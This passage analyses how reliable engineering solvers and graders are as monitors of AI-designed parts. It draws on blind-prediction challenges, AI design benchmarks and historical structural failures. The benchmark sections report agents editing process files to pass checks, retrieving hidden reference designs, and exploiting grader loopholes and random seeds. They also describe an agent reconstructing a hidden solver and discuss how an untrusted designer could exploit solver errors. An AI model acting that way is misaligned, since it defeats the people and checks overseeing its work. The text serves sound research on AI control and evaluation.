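The bracket examples assumed that a solver's typical error was about 5%. To find the actual typical error for a given kind of part, engineers have to predict how the part will behave, test it and compare the prediction with the measurement. The best evidence comes from blind predictions, which analysts submit before they see the test result.

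### The Sandia Fracture Challenges

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has organised three public rounds of blind predictions about how metal tears. Volunteer teams received a drawing of a specimen and measurements from simpler test pieces of the same metal. They could use any method, and most chose finite elements. Tearing is hard to predict because the metal stretches permanently, thins and cracks before it breaks.

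| Round | Specimen | Teams | Quantities predicted | Predictions within the measured range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Notched steel plate with three holes | 13 | Crack path; force and notch opening at the first and second cracks | Second crack: 7 teams for force, 1 for opening |
| 2014 | Titanium alloy sheet with two slots and three holes, pulled at two speeds | 14 | Crack path; force at two openings; peak force | 17 of 84 values (20%) |
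| 2017 | 3D-printed steel bar with internal channels and a cavity | 21 | Force at four displacements; surface strain | 19 of 82 forces (23%) |

The measured range runs from the lowest to the highest result among nominally identical specimens. This range can be narrow, so some of the predictions that fell outside it were close. If the range is widened by 10% at each end, half the teams in 2014 predicted every force within it.

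*The Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce, Kramer and colleagues, 2014) reports the 2012 round, in which teams predicted how a notched plate would crack. Nearly all the teams predicted the force at the first crack to within the scatter of the tests, but only a few predicted how far the notch would have opened by then. Just before the crack, the plate was stretching at an almost constant force, so a team could be wrong about when the crack would start and still get the force right. In nine plates that tore along the same path, the force at the first crack varied only from 8,127 to 8,416 newtons, while the opening varied from 1.98 to 2.78 millimetres. A control protocol that limits the opening therefore needs the solver's error for the opening rather than its error for the force.

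Of the sixteen plates that three laboratories tested, twelve tore along one path and four along another. The organisers later found that most of the notches were slightly too wide, which left the strip of metal between the notch and one hole up to 0.09 millimetres narrower than the 1.32 millimetres on the drawing. Plates in which this strip was unusually narrow tended to tear through it. No team had varied the dimensions within the machining tolerance before submitting its prediction.

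Most of the 2014 predictions overestimated the strength of the titanium sheet. *The second Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce, Kramer and colleagues, 2016) lists every team's forces. One team made an arithmetic mistake. Of the other 13 teams' predictions of peak force in the slow test, 12 were above the highest measured value. The median prediction was 10% above the measured average, and the highest was 23% above it. In a test a thousand times faster, one team predicted a peak of 33,600 newtons, 64% above the measured average of 20,436.

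The teams did better in 2017. *The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2019) reports that all 21 teams predicted where the printed bar would break, although seven of them came from one university and shared some information. When the bar had stretched by 0.25 millimetres, 19 predictions were within 10% of the average measured force. At 1.00 millimetre, with the bars close to breaking, the measured forces ranged from 5.5 to 7.5 kilonewtons and the predictions from almost zero to 9. Thirteen of the 20 predictions were too low and three were too high. Only two teams stayed inside the measured range, or within 1% of it, at all four displacements compared. Averaged over the whole test, the teams' errors ranged from 3% to 41% of the peak force, with a median of 13%, even after some teams had corrected mistakes.

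A monitor could not have used the 2014 errors to correct the 2017 predictions. Almost every team overestimated the peak force in 2014, but in 2017 eight predictions were clearly too high and eleven were clearly too low.

The 2017 teams were much less accurate when they predicted strain at particular points on the surface. Early in the test, the metal at one point above an internal channel shortened slightly, which no team had predicted. The strains there were close to the smallest that the cameras could detect. Near the hole where the bar broke, 19 teams underestimated the final strain. Comparing two of these teams' analyses would not reveal the error, because both underestimated the strain.

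### Errors from the solver and errors from the analyst

Many of the 2017 teams used the same commercial program, so much of the spread came from what they put into it. Of the two most accurate teams, one calculated each short time step directly from the last, and the other solved for a balance of forces at every step. Across all the teams, the direct method had a larger average force error (17.4% against 14.5%) but a smaller average strain error (3.7% against 5.1%). Kramer and colleagues conclude that the choice of method did not determine success.

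Some errors came from the equations used to model the material. A standard formula predicts when a metal will start to deform permanently under any combination of pulling and shearing. The titanium alloy started to deform permanently in shear at 88% of the stress the formula gives, and teams that relied on the formula predicted forces that were off by about 10%.

Other errors came from how analysts set up the problem. In 2014, the testing machine held the sheet with pins that let it rotate. Several teams prevented this rotation in their models, which made the modeled sheet too stiff. Seven teams missed the peak force by more than the 10% allowance, and six of them had already overestimated the force early in the test. Boyce and colleagues name the treatment of the pins as one of the most common causes.

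Some teams also made plain mistakes. The team with the arithmetic error had counted the force at one node instead of adding the forces at all the nodes on the boundary. Its predicted peak was 1,973 newtons, about a tenth of the true value. In 2017, six teams found errors in their work after they saw the measurements. One had entered the metal's stiffness in the wrong direction relative to the printing and had allowed the bar to twist. Correcting both errors changed its predicted force at 1.00 millimetre from 23% too low to 1% too low. Four others had made mistakes extracting or reporting their results. Some teams said they had checked their work less carefully than usual because nothing depended on the results, so professional analyses may contain fewer such errors.

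A monitor can reduce this variation by using one script to set the supports, build the mesh and extract the results. But if the script contains a mistake, the monitor will repeat it for every design. The comparison with measurements should therefore cover the whole script as well as the solver, and should be repeated whenever the script changes. Boyce and colleagues recommend using at least two independent teams for analyses on which lives depend.

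The supplier's published properties for the 2017 steel differed considerably from those of the printed test pieces. A monitor should therefore use material data measured on pieces made in the same way as the part, preferably in the same batch.

### Blood flow through a nozzle and a pump

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) organised similar comparisons for fluid solvers, which companies use to design devices that carry blood. The first device was a nozzle, a tube 12 millimetres wide with a throat 4 millimetres wide and 40 millimetres long. The throat opened through a cone at one end and an abrupt step at the other. Twenty-eight groups predicted the flow at five rates, from smooth to turbulent, and three laboratories measured it. According to *FDA's Nozzle Numerical Simulation Challenge*, the simulations differed considerably from each other and from the measurements. *Preliminary Results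 of FDA's "Critical Path" Project* (Stewart, Day and colleagues, 2009) also noted that the groups' modelling decisions varied.

The jet leaving the throat was especially difficult to measure precisely when the flow was between smooth and turbulent, because small disturbances upstream can then change where the jet breaks up. The laboratories' measurements of the jet's size and speed had an uncertainty of about 60%, compared with about 10% for velocities at most other places. An error analysis suggested that closer control of the flow rate, the fluid's viscosity and the incoming turbulence could reduce the 60% to about 15%. Until that uncertainty was reduced, anyone using a solver as a monitor could not tell how much of a mismatch between the predicted and measured jet came from the solver.

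The second device was a blood pump, for which the FDA received 24 sets of predictions. Ponnaluri, Hariharan and colleagues note that the predictions were blind for both devices. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that 57% of the pressure predictions for the pump were within one standard deviation of the measured values. Only 37% of the 52 submissions for the two devices included predictions of damage to red blood cells, a direct concern for patients. A good match on pressure is weak evidence that a solver predicts blood damage accurately.

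### Comparing predictions with finished chips

Chip engineers call this kind of comparison "silicon correlation". Factories put small test circuits on wafers, often in the narrow strips between chips. A common one is the ring oscillator, an odd number of inverters connected in a loop so that the signal keeps flipping. If the ring has N inverters with an average delay d, its period is 2Nd.

If the cell library predicts a delay of 10 picoseconds for each inverter, a ring of 101 inverters should oscillate at 495 megahertz. If the measured frequency is 470 megahertz, the real delay is about 10.5 picoseconds, or 5.3% longer. In the earlier timing example, making the register and logic delays 5.3% longer would reduce the slack from 0.07 to about 0.023 nanoseconds, so the path would still pass.

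A slow ring may come from a wafer near the slow end of normal manufacturing variation rather than from an error in the library, so engineers compare measurements from many wafers with the predictions for several corners. A ring also averages out random differences between its inverters. If individual delays vary by 5%, the average over 101 inverters varies by about 0.5%, while the total delay of a ten-gate path varies by about 1.6%. The wires in a ring are short, so measuring it provides little evidence about wire delays.

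To test complete paths, engineers can raise the clock frequency until a register captures the wrong value. They usually start with the paths that the timing analyzer ranks as slowest. This shows how accurate the analyzer is on those paths, but it can miss a slow path that the analyzer wrongly ranks as fast. Measuring some random paths as well would give a monitor more information.

Factories tend to keep such measurements confidential because they reveal how well a process performs. A company that checks AI-designed chips may therefore have to rely on measurements of its own earlier chips.

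### Setting a margin from measured errors

With enough comparisons, a monitor can base its safety margin on measured errors. The simplest method uses the worst past error. If n past predictions and a new one are all of the same kind, each is equally likely to have the largest error. The probability that the new error exceeds all the past ones is then

1/(n + 1).

In the slow titanium test, the largest overestimate among 13 teams was 23%. If a fourteenth team of the same kind had analyzed the sheet, the probability that it would overestimate by more than 23% would have been 1/14, or about 7%. The monitor would need 99 past comparisons to reduce that probability to 1%.

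A monitor that always runs the same script can use its own record instead. Suppose it has predicted the strengths of 20 brackets, which engineers then broke. The ratio of predicted to measured strength averaged m = 1.05, with a standard deviation of s = 0.08. If the ratios follow a normal distribution, there is a 95% chance that the next bracket's ratio will be below

m + t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

The factor t allows for the limited number of tests. For 20 brackets, t is 1.73, so the protocol should require a predicted strength at least 19% above the strength needed. If the same average and spread came from only five brackets, t would be 2.13 and the required margin would be 24%.

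Analysts' own estimates of their uncertainty are a poor substitute for such a record. In 2014, teams could give a range with each prediction. Of the 84 predictions, 17 were within the measured range, and another 16 were outside it but had ranges that overlapped it. The other 51 did not match by either standard.

### Why the margin does not cover an untrusted designer

Both calculations assume that the solver is about as accurate on the next part as it was on the tested ones. But an untrusted designer chooses the next part, so it can look for a shape on which the solver is much less accurate. Even an honest designer can end up with such a shape, because optimization favours designs whose performance the solver overestimates. The measured error is a useful minimum for the margin, but it does not limit the solver's error on a part chosen to make that error large.

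To make the problems difficult, Sandia's organisers placed the holes in the first two rounds so that two kinds of failure would compete. But they needed tests that several laboratories could repeat, so they avoided buckling, surface damage and large stresses left over from manufacture, and they loaded the specimens by simple pulling. These choices made the comparison fairer but excluded conditions in which a solver might have larger errors. Boyce and colleagues list welds, bolted assemblies, high temperatures and loads that change direction as subjects for later rounds, and a hostile designer would be free to use any of these.

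Printed metal contains small voids and has a rough surface, and the plain test pieces varied considerably in when they broke. The 2017 bar with the channels varied less, probably because its large holes concentrated the stress so strongly that the small defects had little influence. Kramer and colleagues point out that shape optimization often produces thin, branching parts that behave more like the plain test pieces. A margin based on the bar could therefore be too small for a thin printed bracket, even if its designer did not intend to exploit the difference.

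## Experiments with AI agents graded by simulators and design rules

In several experiments published since August 2026, AI agents produced designs and engineering software graded them, whereas Sandia's teams predicted the behaviour of parts that someone else had drawn. Because the agents chose the designs, they could settle on whatever the software rewarded. The researchers did not manufacture the designs, so a pass means only that the software accepted them. The researchers found mistaken passes by reading the agents' logs, attacking their own graders or repeating simulations under different conditions.

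A grader can accept a bad design for three reasons. The agent may have tampered with the grader or the files it uses. The task may be badly specified, so that a design meets every stated requirement without doing its job. The simulator's physics may be wrong for that design. Isolating the grader protects it from tampering but doesn't correct a bad specification or the wrong physics.

### How often the designs passed

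*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, published in September 2026, reports 2,250 attempts at its fifty circuit tasks. Fifteen configurations, each combining a language model with an agent program and a reasoning setting, tried every task three times. Claude Fable 5 passed 78.0% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5 passed 69.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 68.0%. MiMo 2.5 Pro and GLM-5.2 each passed 8.0%. The team had removed proposed tasks that agents solved easily in trial runs, so these percentages apply to a deliberately difficult set.

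The number of electrical checks per task ranges from 11, for a 2-megahertz oscillator, to 2,083, for a converter that turns 32 digital codes into 32 voltages. The verifier simulates the converter at 11 combinations of manufacturing process, supply voltage and temperature, and with eight fixed sets of random differences between its transistors. In each of these 19 cases, it makes 94 checks on the accuracy, spacing and order of the output levels, which gives 1,786. It also makes 27 checks on properties such as power and output resistance at each of the 11 combinations, which adds 297.

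Many of these checks overlap, so passing all 2,083 is weaker evidence than passing 2,083 independent checks. Eight samples are also too few to show much about random variation. Eight passes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% among manufactured converters, by the earlier formula for Monte Carlo simulation. That limit holds only if the agent did not tune its circuit to those eight samples.

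Almost all the failures were electrical. The verifier rejected 24 netlists for breaking the rules on permitted components and commands. The other 1,364 unsuccessful attempts were not rejected for this reason, but their circuits missed at least one electrical requirement or did not simulate properly.

The verifier gives no feedback during an attempt, so an agent can produce a passing circuit without knowing it and then break it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had a passing analog-to-digital converter after 16 minutes but kept editing. In the version it submitted at 59 minutes, the output no longer rose steadily with the input voltage, and the converter failed. The team found this pattern in 15 of the 990 six-hour runs it audited. A control protocol should therefore check the exact version that will be manufactured, even if an earlier version passed and the later changes look small.

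*PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, November 2026) reported how well agents design photonic devices, which guide and process light on a chip. It gave 11 agent configurations 26 tasks. Ten tasks asked the agent to rebuild a published device, and the other 16 were open-ended, such as designing a chip that separates four wavelengths of light into four outputs using microscopic rings and electric heaters. The agents normally had two hours and could send up to 40 trial versions to the evaluator.

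All 16 open-ended tasks include a design-rule check, and 15 also compare the layout with its intended connections. Other checks cover, for example, current, temperature and whether the simulation converged. The evaluator measures a design's performance only if it passes every check.

GPT-6 Astra produced valid designs for all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two came within 5% of every performance target. Opus 5.5 produced 15 valid designs and GPT-6.1 Sol produced 14, and each also met the targets on two tasks. Across all configurations, about 60% of the 176 open-ended submissions were valid and about 10% met the targets. All 110 rebuilt devices were valid, and 25 met the targets. The targets were demanding, so these figures do not show how often an ordinary valid layout would disappoint its user.

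One submission for a four-port optical switch passed the design-rule check although two of its heaters were each connected to three electrical nets. A connectivity check then found the fault.

Singh and Dubey, in *CADEngBench*, found a similar gap in 40 mechanical design tasks. CADCoder, an AI model specialised in writing CAD programs, produced a working solid in 39 of them. Only two of these solids kept their intended relationships when the test changed their dimensions, and only one passed the whole test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, passed the whole test on 22 tasks. The test's final stage uses textbook formulas rather than finite-element analysis, so a pass covers only behaviour that those formulas describe.

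### Tampering with the grader

Some agents tried to alter temperature coefficients in the process design kit (PDK) during trial runs, while the tasks for *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* were being prepared. These coefficients set how strongly a component changes as it warms up. Two of the tasks ask for a voltage reference that drifts by no more than 50 parts per million per degree, or 60 microvolts per degree for a 1.2-volt output. An agent that could edit the coefficients might meet that limit without improving the reference. The verifier now uses its own protected copy of the PDK, so an agent that edits the copy in its workspace distorts its own simulations without changing the verifier's results.

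The team does not report how many attempts it found or which models made them. The 24 rejected netlists in the main experiment are not a count of these attempts, because an agent can use a forbidden component by mistake.

Agents can also undermine a test by reading files they should not see. In *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026), agents design instruments that steer beams of neutrons onto a sample so that scientists can study the structure of materials. In four of seven pilot runs, the agent retrieved the reference design with tools it had permission to use. This did not alter the grader, but an agent that copies the reference can pass without doing any design work. Ding and Do then disabled those tools and scanned the log of every later run. No agent retrieved a reference in those runs.

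These reports show that agents told only to produce a good design sometimes interfere with test files or open the answer. The reports do not reliably estimate how often this happens.

### Badly specified tasks

Researchers have documented bad specifications much more thoroughly. Ding and Do, who published NeutronGym in October 2026, attacked their own grading before relying on their results. NeutronGym uses the simulator McStas, which follows randomly generated neutrons through an instrument and counts those that reach each detector. The grader compares these counts, or properties of the beam such as its width, with a target.

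The tests used several kinds of instrument. A guide is a mirrored channel that carries neutrons to a sample, and a bender is a curved guide that filters out short wavelengths. A small-angle scattering instrument sends a narrow beam through two pinholes and then through a sample. The sample deflects a few neutrons towards a detector, and an absorbing plate called a beam stop blocks the rest. The table lists the nine failures that Ding and Do found, grouped by what the grader lacked.

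| What the grader lacked | What happened |
|---|---|
| A lower limit on the width of the detected pattern | Undeflected neutrons leaked past the beam stop and raised the score |
| A check that the beam stop covers the direct beam | Pinholes at their widest setting passed 8 of 25 tasks through the same leak |
| Requirements that differ enough between tasks | One fixed design passed about half the tasks |
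| A target that the instructions do not give away | A rule that copied two limits from the instructions passed 96.3% of tasks |
| A target that requires the bender to filter | Any sufficiently transparent bender passed about a quarter of the tasks |
| A repeat run with new random numbers | The best of 30 noisy simulations missed its own target when repeated |
| Enough simulated neutrons | A sound design appeared to exceed a physical limit by 14% |
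| A check on the search routine's output | The routine ignored its limits and returned a width of 2.1 metres |
| A reliable way to identify the main detector | The grader read the wrong detector and failed correct instruments |

Only the first five of the nine are ways to score without designing anything, though Ding and Do describe all nine that way. Reading the wrong detector and simulating too few neutrons made the grader reject or flag sound instruments. The faulty search routine and the unrepeated simulation affected the targets agents had to reach.

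The leak past the beam stop is a clear false acceptance. An instrument that no AI had designed, with both pinholes as wide as possible, scored 11,992 times its target on one task. McStas had simulated the leak correctly, but the grader wrongly counted every neutron that reached the detector as a useful measurement. An upper limit on the width of the pattern could not catch the leak, because the leaked beam lands near the centre and makes the pattern narrower. The leak had also corrupted the grader's reference results, as 22 of 35 stored best designs depended on it.

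A different problem is that the copying rule, a program that set a neutron guide's exit width and mirror coating strength to their limits, passed 96.3% of the tasks. The agent had to deliver as many neutrons as possible through the guide. The exit could be no wider than the sample, and the mirrors could not reflect neutrons at more than a stated angle. The largest angle is about 0.099° × m × λ, where m is the strength of the mirror coating and λ is the wavelength in ångströms. For a wavelength of 5 ångströms and a limit of 1°, the strongest permitted coating has m = 2.02.

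Before they found this rule, Ding and Do had trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, with the grader's score as its reward. Its pass rate rose from 18.0% to 98.7%. This rise may not show that the model had learned to design guides, because on 150 tasks that both attempted, the copying rule's number of passes was within two of the trained model's.

This matters more for a benchmark than for a monitor. The guides from the copying rule met the target in simulation, so a factory would have no reason to reject them for being easy to find. But an instrument that leaks its direct beam onto the detector would be useless for measuring scattering. Of the five failures that let someone score without design work, the two involving the leak are therefore the most relevant to checking an untrusted designer.

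Ding and Do now test each group of tasks without AI before they use it. They try a grid of fixed designs, simple rules based on the instructions, and each task's solution on all the other tasks. They reject the group if a copying rule works, or if they can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the best fixed design passes more than 20% of tasks. A monitor's owner could similarly submit crude designs that an engineer knows are bad. If one passes, the owner needs to improve the specification before giving it to an AI designer.

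*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, the circuit benchmark, also leaves some properties unspecified. Of its fifty tasks, 35 permit ideal passive components such as resistors and capacitors, and most do not limit their size. An ideal capacitor of 1 nanofarad takes up no space in a simulation, but at a typical density of 2 femtofarads per square micrometre, a real one would cover half a square millimetre, far more than a small amplifier. The team warns that a circuit can pass with impractical component values or area.

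The stent study in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* avoided a similar loophole. A stent shortens as it expands, and too much shortening is undesirable. The original stent is 39 millimetres long and shortens by 1.33 millimetres, or 3.4%. A 41-millimetre stent that also shortens by 1.33 millimetres shortens by only 3.2%, but this is no real improvement. In early tests, two of three answers from a model that knew the part was a stent lengthened it, so the team set the limit in millimetres.

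### Passing by luck

Ding and Do discarded the guide tasks that the copying rule could solve, then created a version with hidden answers. The grader simulates a design that the agent never sees, and the agent must match the width and spread of that design's beam to within 5%. Training raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 11.3% to 76.7% (230 of 300 tasks). The best fixed design passed 4.0% of the tasks.

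McStas uses random numbers, so two simulations of the same instrument give slightly different results. For each task, the grader starts from the same number, called a seed, which makes the result repeatable. But the agent could revise its design against that seed for up to ten turns, so some designs probably passed because they suited those random numbers.

Ding and Do simulated the 230 passing designs again with three fresh seeds, and 80% passed all three times while 5% failed all three times. Most of the failures were close to the 5% limit. A monitor that accepted all 230 after one run would have accepted about 12 designs that failed every repeat and about 34 that gave mixed results. Choosing new seeds after the designer submits its final version can reduce this error.

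Longer training also widened the gap between the reward and the result that Ding and Do wanted. The model passed 50.0% of a separate set of tasks after 120 training steps, 73.0% after 220 and 56.7% after 340, while its average reward during training kept rising. This was a single training run, so the decline might not recur, but it shows why the score used for training cannot be the only evidence that the training worked.

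### Wrong physics

There is little evidence that agents exploit errors in a simulator's physics, partly because these experiments could not easily detect it. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, the agents and the verifier use the same simulator and transistor models, so both would overrate the same amplifiers. Momeni and colleagues rebuild and simulate each final photonic design in a separate container, but they use the same calculation that produced the agent's earlier feedback. Their procedure can therefore expose a forged result but not a design that benefits from an error in the calculation.

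The circuit run that left its transistor model's validity range is only a partial example. The agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, was far from a solution when it enlarged the output transistors. Its last circuit that still simulated met only the power limit and had a static error of 11.0%, against a permitted 0.01%. With the enlarged transistors, the simulator could not find an operating point, which is the set of steady voltages that later analyses start from, so the verifier marked every check that depended on it as failed. The agent gained nothing, but the rejection depended on the missing result. If the simulator had returned a plausible answer, the electrical checks would not have rejected the circuit for leaving the range.

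Of these experiments, only the stent study checked an AI-made design in a second, fuller simulation, where the 25% improvement shrank to 14%. In a later run with 15 simulations, GPT-6 Astra chose values for up to about 1,200 of the stent's roughly 1,650 adjustable dimensions and lowered the main strain score by 32%. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* does not report a fuller simulation of the later design, so nobody knows how much of the 32% reduction would remain.

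The stent team did observe a language model reacting to an error in the simulation, where the three artificial supports add unrealistic strain to nearby bends. In one test, the team gave GPT-6 Astra the same numbers without mentioning a stent or any physics. The model moved a connecting link away from one of the affected bends, which did not improve the score and increased the stent's shortening by 66%. When the model knew what the part was, it instead made the struts more uniform, which lowered the score by 7.5%. In this case, knowing the physics kept the honest model from reacting to the error.

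Tosca, a conventional shape optimizer without a language model, went further in the wrong direction. It was set to reduce the peak stress on the surfaces it could move. That stress kept falling, to 39% below its starting value, while strain built up in small regions next to those surfaces that the target did not include. The team's strain score was best after two updates and then worsened. The incomplete target and the material model's constant stress at high strain both contributed to the problem.

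The team tested whether the AI agent used its simulation results by swapping the strains between similar bends and letting the agent continue. Of the 18 bends it then expected to be most strained, 14 were among the five worst in the false results and only one was among the five worst in the real ones. When the agent was given the real results, 12 of its 18 predictions were among the five worst bends. The test involved only a few continuations, but it suggests that an error in the calculated strains would lead even an honest agent to expect high strain at the wrong bends.

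### A physical limit as a check

One way to catch some simulator errors is to compare the result with a law of physics that no design can break. Mirrors, pinholes and other passive optics can redirect neutrons, but they cannot make a beam brighter than its source when brightness counts neutrons per unit of area, angle and wavelength. Ding and Do therefore calculate a ceiling on the number of neutrons per second that can reach a detector:

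I ≤ Φ × A × Ω × Δλ.

Here Φ is the brightness of the source, A is the detector's area, Ω is the range of directions it accepts, and Δλ is the range of wavelengths. Suppose the source emits 10⁸ neutrons per second per square centimetre, steradian and ångström. If the detector has an area of 4 square centimetres and accepts neutrons within 0.5° of the axis in both directions, Ω is about 0.000305 steradians. With a wavelength range of 1 ångström, at most about 122,000 neutrons per second can reach the detector. The grader rejects any result more than 10% above this limit, or above about 134,000 neutrons per second.

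The 10% allowance covers random noise and small approximations in the simulated source. The best legitimate guides reached 93% to 99% of the ceiling. Ding and Do also tried 56 extreme designs, and the highest legitimate result was 1.6% above the ceiling. The only larger excess they describe, 14%, was a false alarm that occurred because only 250 simulated neutrons had reached the detector. With ten times as many simulated neutrons, the same design's result fell to 99% of the ceiling. The check now applies only when enough neutrons reach the detector.

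The ceiling needs no reference design, and an agent cannot raise it by finding a better arrangement of mirrors. However, it rules out only impossible results. If a guide delivers 80% of the maximum and a faulty simulator reports 95%, the guide still passes. The leak past the beam stop also obeys the law, because the leaked neutrons do come from the source. Ding and Do use the ceiling only for tasks that reward high intensity, and rely on other requirements to exclude leaks.

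Momeni and colleagues apply the same idea to light. Their photonic devices have no internal source of optical power, so the combined output cannot exceed the input. For many of the tasks, the evaluator rejects a design if its calculated output is more than 1% above the input. Similar limits exist in other fields. A passive circuit cannot deliver more energy than it has received, and the supports of a stationary bracket must balance its load.

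### Simulations that agents set up themselves

A separate danger is that an agent writing a simulation's inputs can get them wrong, as the weakest model did in the bar test from *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*. The stent team wrote the loads, supports and scoring itself and kept them out of the agent's control.

Momeni and colleagues found similar mistakes in the private calculations that agents made while designing. They had GPT-5.6 Sol review the logs of 54 open-ended runs, and it flagged inadequate validation in half of Gemini 4 Argon's 14 runs. In one, Gemini 4 Argon calculated a heater's effect in isolation and described the result as exact, although the evaluator models how all thirty heated zones warm one another. In another run, GLM 5.3 Flash found a sign error and calculated the correction, but kept using the old values. No human has checked GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements, so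 the percentages based on them are uncertain.

These mistakes could mislead the agents, but they could not make a failing device pass, because the evaluator runs its own simulation and does not use the agent's plots, measurements or scores. A company that relied on the agent's simulation report would not have this protection, and an honest report of a wrong calculation would be enough to make it accept a failing device.

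### Rebuilding a hidden solver

A designer that cannot open the monitor's solver might still reconstruct it from its results. PhysicsX's *How an AI Agent Cracked an Industry Benchmark* (2026) describes such a case from August. PhysicsX builds AI models that imitate physics solvers and had been competing on a public test from the aerospace company Safran. The task is to predict the deformation and stress in a notched square under load. Safran provides 500 solved examples, including the shape, the pressure and five numbers that describe the material, but not the solver's code or the equations that link stress to strain.

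A PhysicsX researcher asked an agent, Composer 2.5 Fast, whether it could work out the simulator from the data. With help from Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the agent proposed equations for the material, wrote its own solver and compared the results with the examples. When a fitted constant came out as 1.0535, the agent reasoned that a human would probably not have chosen that value, so it looked for a better equation. The finished solver matched the examples to about one part in 100 million and had zero error on the public leaderboard, to the precision shown.

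The agent also discovered that the leaderboard counted only the even-numbered test cases. An older PhysicsX model's score on all 200 cases differed by 2.1% from its leaderboard score, which suggested that the leaderboard used only some of them. The agent then tested 85 possible selections to find which ones.

An untrusted designer with a copy like this could search for the solver's errors in private and submit only the design that exploited them, so a limit on the number of submissions would offer little protection. However, the solver in the Safran test was unusually easy to reconstruct because the part was flat, a typical simulation in the copy took less than half a second, and every example included detailed maps of stress and movement. A control protocol that returns only "accept" or "reject" would reveal far less. But an agent would not need to reconstruct a solver that anyone can download,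 such as the circuit simulator in *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*.

### Deliberate flaws

None of these experiments was designed to measure deliberate sabotage. No researcher asked an agent to design an amplifier that would fail after a year, or a stent with a weakness the finite-element model could not detect. PhysicsX's agent did reconstruct the solver, but a researcher had told it to, and the purpose was to predict the right answers.

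Momeni and colleagues came closest, with two versions of a task that openly encouraged agents to attack the evaluator instead of solving the design problem. In the runs that finished, the agents declined or stopped without trying. The team considers these tests too limited to show that the evaluator can withstand an attack, and left them out of its main results. The tests also concern tampering with the evaluator, which is easier to recognise in a log than a flaw in a device that appears to work.

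## Products that failed after passing their checks

Nobody manufactured the circuits and stents that the AI agents designed, so those experiments cannot show how a flawed design passes its checks and then fails in use. This section therefore draws on investigations of four real products that people designed: a gas platform, an arena roof, a computer chip and a line of diesel cars. The makers or regulators relied on checks that each missed a serious flaw for a different reason.

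### The Sleipner A platform

Sleipner A was a production platform for the North Sea. Its concrete base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts supporting the deck. On 23 August 1991, the builders were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord so they could float the deck over it. A wall cracked, water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank within 18 minutes. All 22 people on board escaped.

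The wall belonged to a tricell, a small triangular space between neighbouring cells, according to *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000). The base had 32 tricells, which were open at the top and filled with water as the base went down. The shaft on the other side of the wall contained air, so the water pressure pushed the wall towards the shaft. Near its ends, the wall had to resist a large shear force, which tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next.

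An engineer can calculate this force by hand. If a wall has length L and the water pressure is p, the total force on each metre of its height is pL. By symmetry, each end carries half:

shear force at each end = pL/2.

NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise for engineers who use simulation, uses a simplified wall 5 metres long. The pressure under 65 metres of seawater is about 0.65 megapascals, so each end of the wall would carry about 1.6 million newtons per metre of height.

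Sleipner's designers took the shear force from a finite-element analysis of the whole structure. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991), the analysis had 23,000 elements, but the calculated shear forces where the wall failed were only 53% of the correct values, a shortfall of 47%. Later accounts put the shortfall at 43% or 45%.

Few of the 23,000 elements were in any one tricell wall. In *Resonating Cultures*, Wackers (2004) reconstructed how the mesh came about from internal reports and interviews with the engineers. The team had filled in the sharp corners of the tricells to shorten the walls, which reduced the number of elements in each wall from six to four. Some elements were also skewed, with corners 13 or 26 degrees off a right angle. After an outside reviewer raised concerns about irregular elements, the team corrected some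 but kept those in the tricell walls, partly because the program's handbook accepted skew angles of up to 45 degrees. In effect, the team granted a waiver with no measurement of how much error it would cause.

The NAFEMS exercise shows how a program can balance the forces on a structure and still report the wrong shear. The forces at the nodes matched the hand calculation exactly, even on a coarse mesh. But adding up the stresses calculated inside the elements across the wall could give a shear force in the wrong direction on the coarse meshes. On the finest mesh, the results still differed by about 20% of the true value, depending on which side of the cut the program used. The exercise used a simpler type of element than the platform's designers did, so it illustrates their error but doesn't reproduce it. Repeating the original analysis with smaller elements would probably have revealed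 the problem.

Stirrups are steel bars that run through the thickness of a concrete wall and strengthen it against shear. On Sleipner A, they stopped just below the place where the wall failed, because the calculated shear force was too low to require any higher up. A bar about 1 metre long crossed each corner of the tricell, but it was too short to make up for the missing stirrups. Collins and colleagues calculate that the wall could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued upwards or the bars had been half a metre longer.

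The formula for the wall's strength, from the Norwegian concrete code of 1977, was also wrong. It overestimated how much compression helps a wall resist shear, and predicted failure at a water depth of 120 metres. The wall had to withstand 70 metres, or 105 with a safety factor of 1.5, so it would have passed by that formula, but it failed at about 65 metres. The owner, Statoil, also concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a sound design, because the joint between the walls needed a separate detailed analysis.

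After the accident, the design firm hired Collins and Vecchio to analyze the wall with a program that models how reinforced concrete cracks. The first run predicted failure at 62 metres, very close to the actual figure, but the analysts already knew that figure, so the result is weaker evidence than a blind prediction. The builder also tested eight full-scale sections, and Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that these tests confirmed the cause.

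Engineers had made manual checks during the design, but they relied on the software to choose where to check. It examined several thousand places under several hundred combinations of load and listed the critical ones. It left out the ends of the tricell walls because it underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength there. A control protocol that sends only borderline results to a person has the same weakness, because a badly wrong result may not look borderline. The engineers designed the replacement base largely by hand, and most of it had been built before the new computer results arrived. The accident cost about $700 million in total.

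### The Hartford Civic Center roof

On 18 January 1978, the roof of an arena in Hartford, Connecticut, collapsed under snow. About 5,000 basketball fans had left a few hours earlier, and nobody was hurt. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) draws on the report by Lev Zetlin Associates, the engineers the city's panel hired to investigate. The roof was carrying 66 to 73 pounds per square foot when it fell, though it should have been able to carry at least 140.

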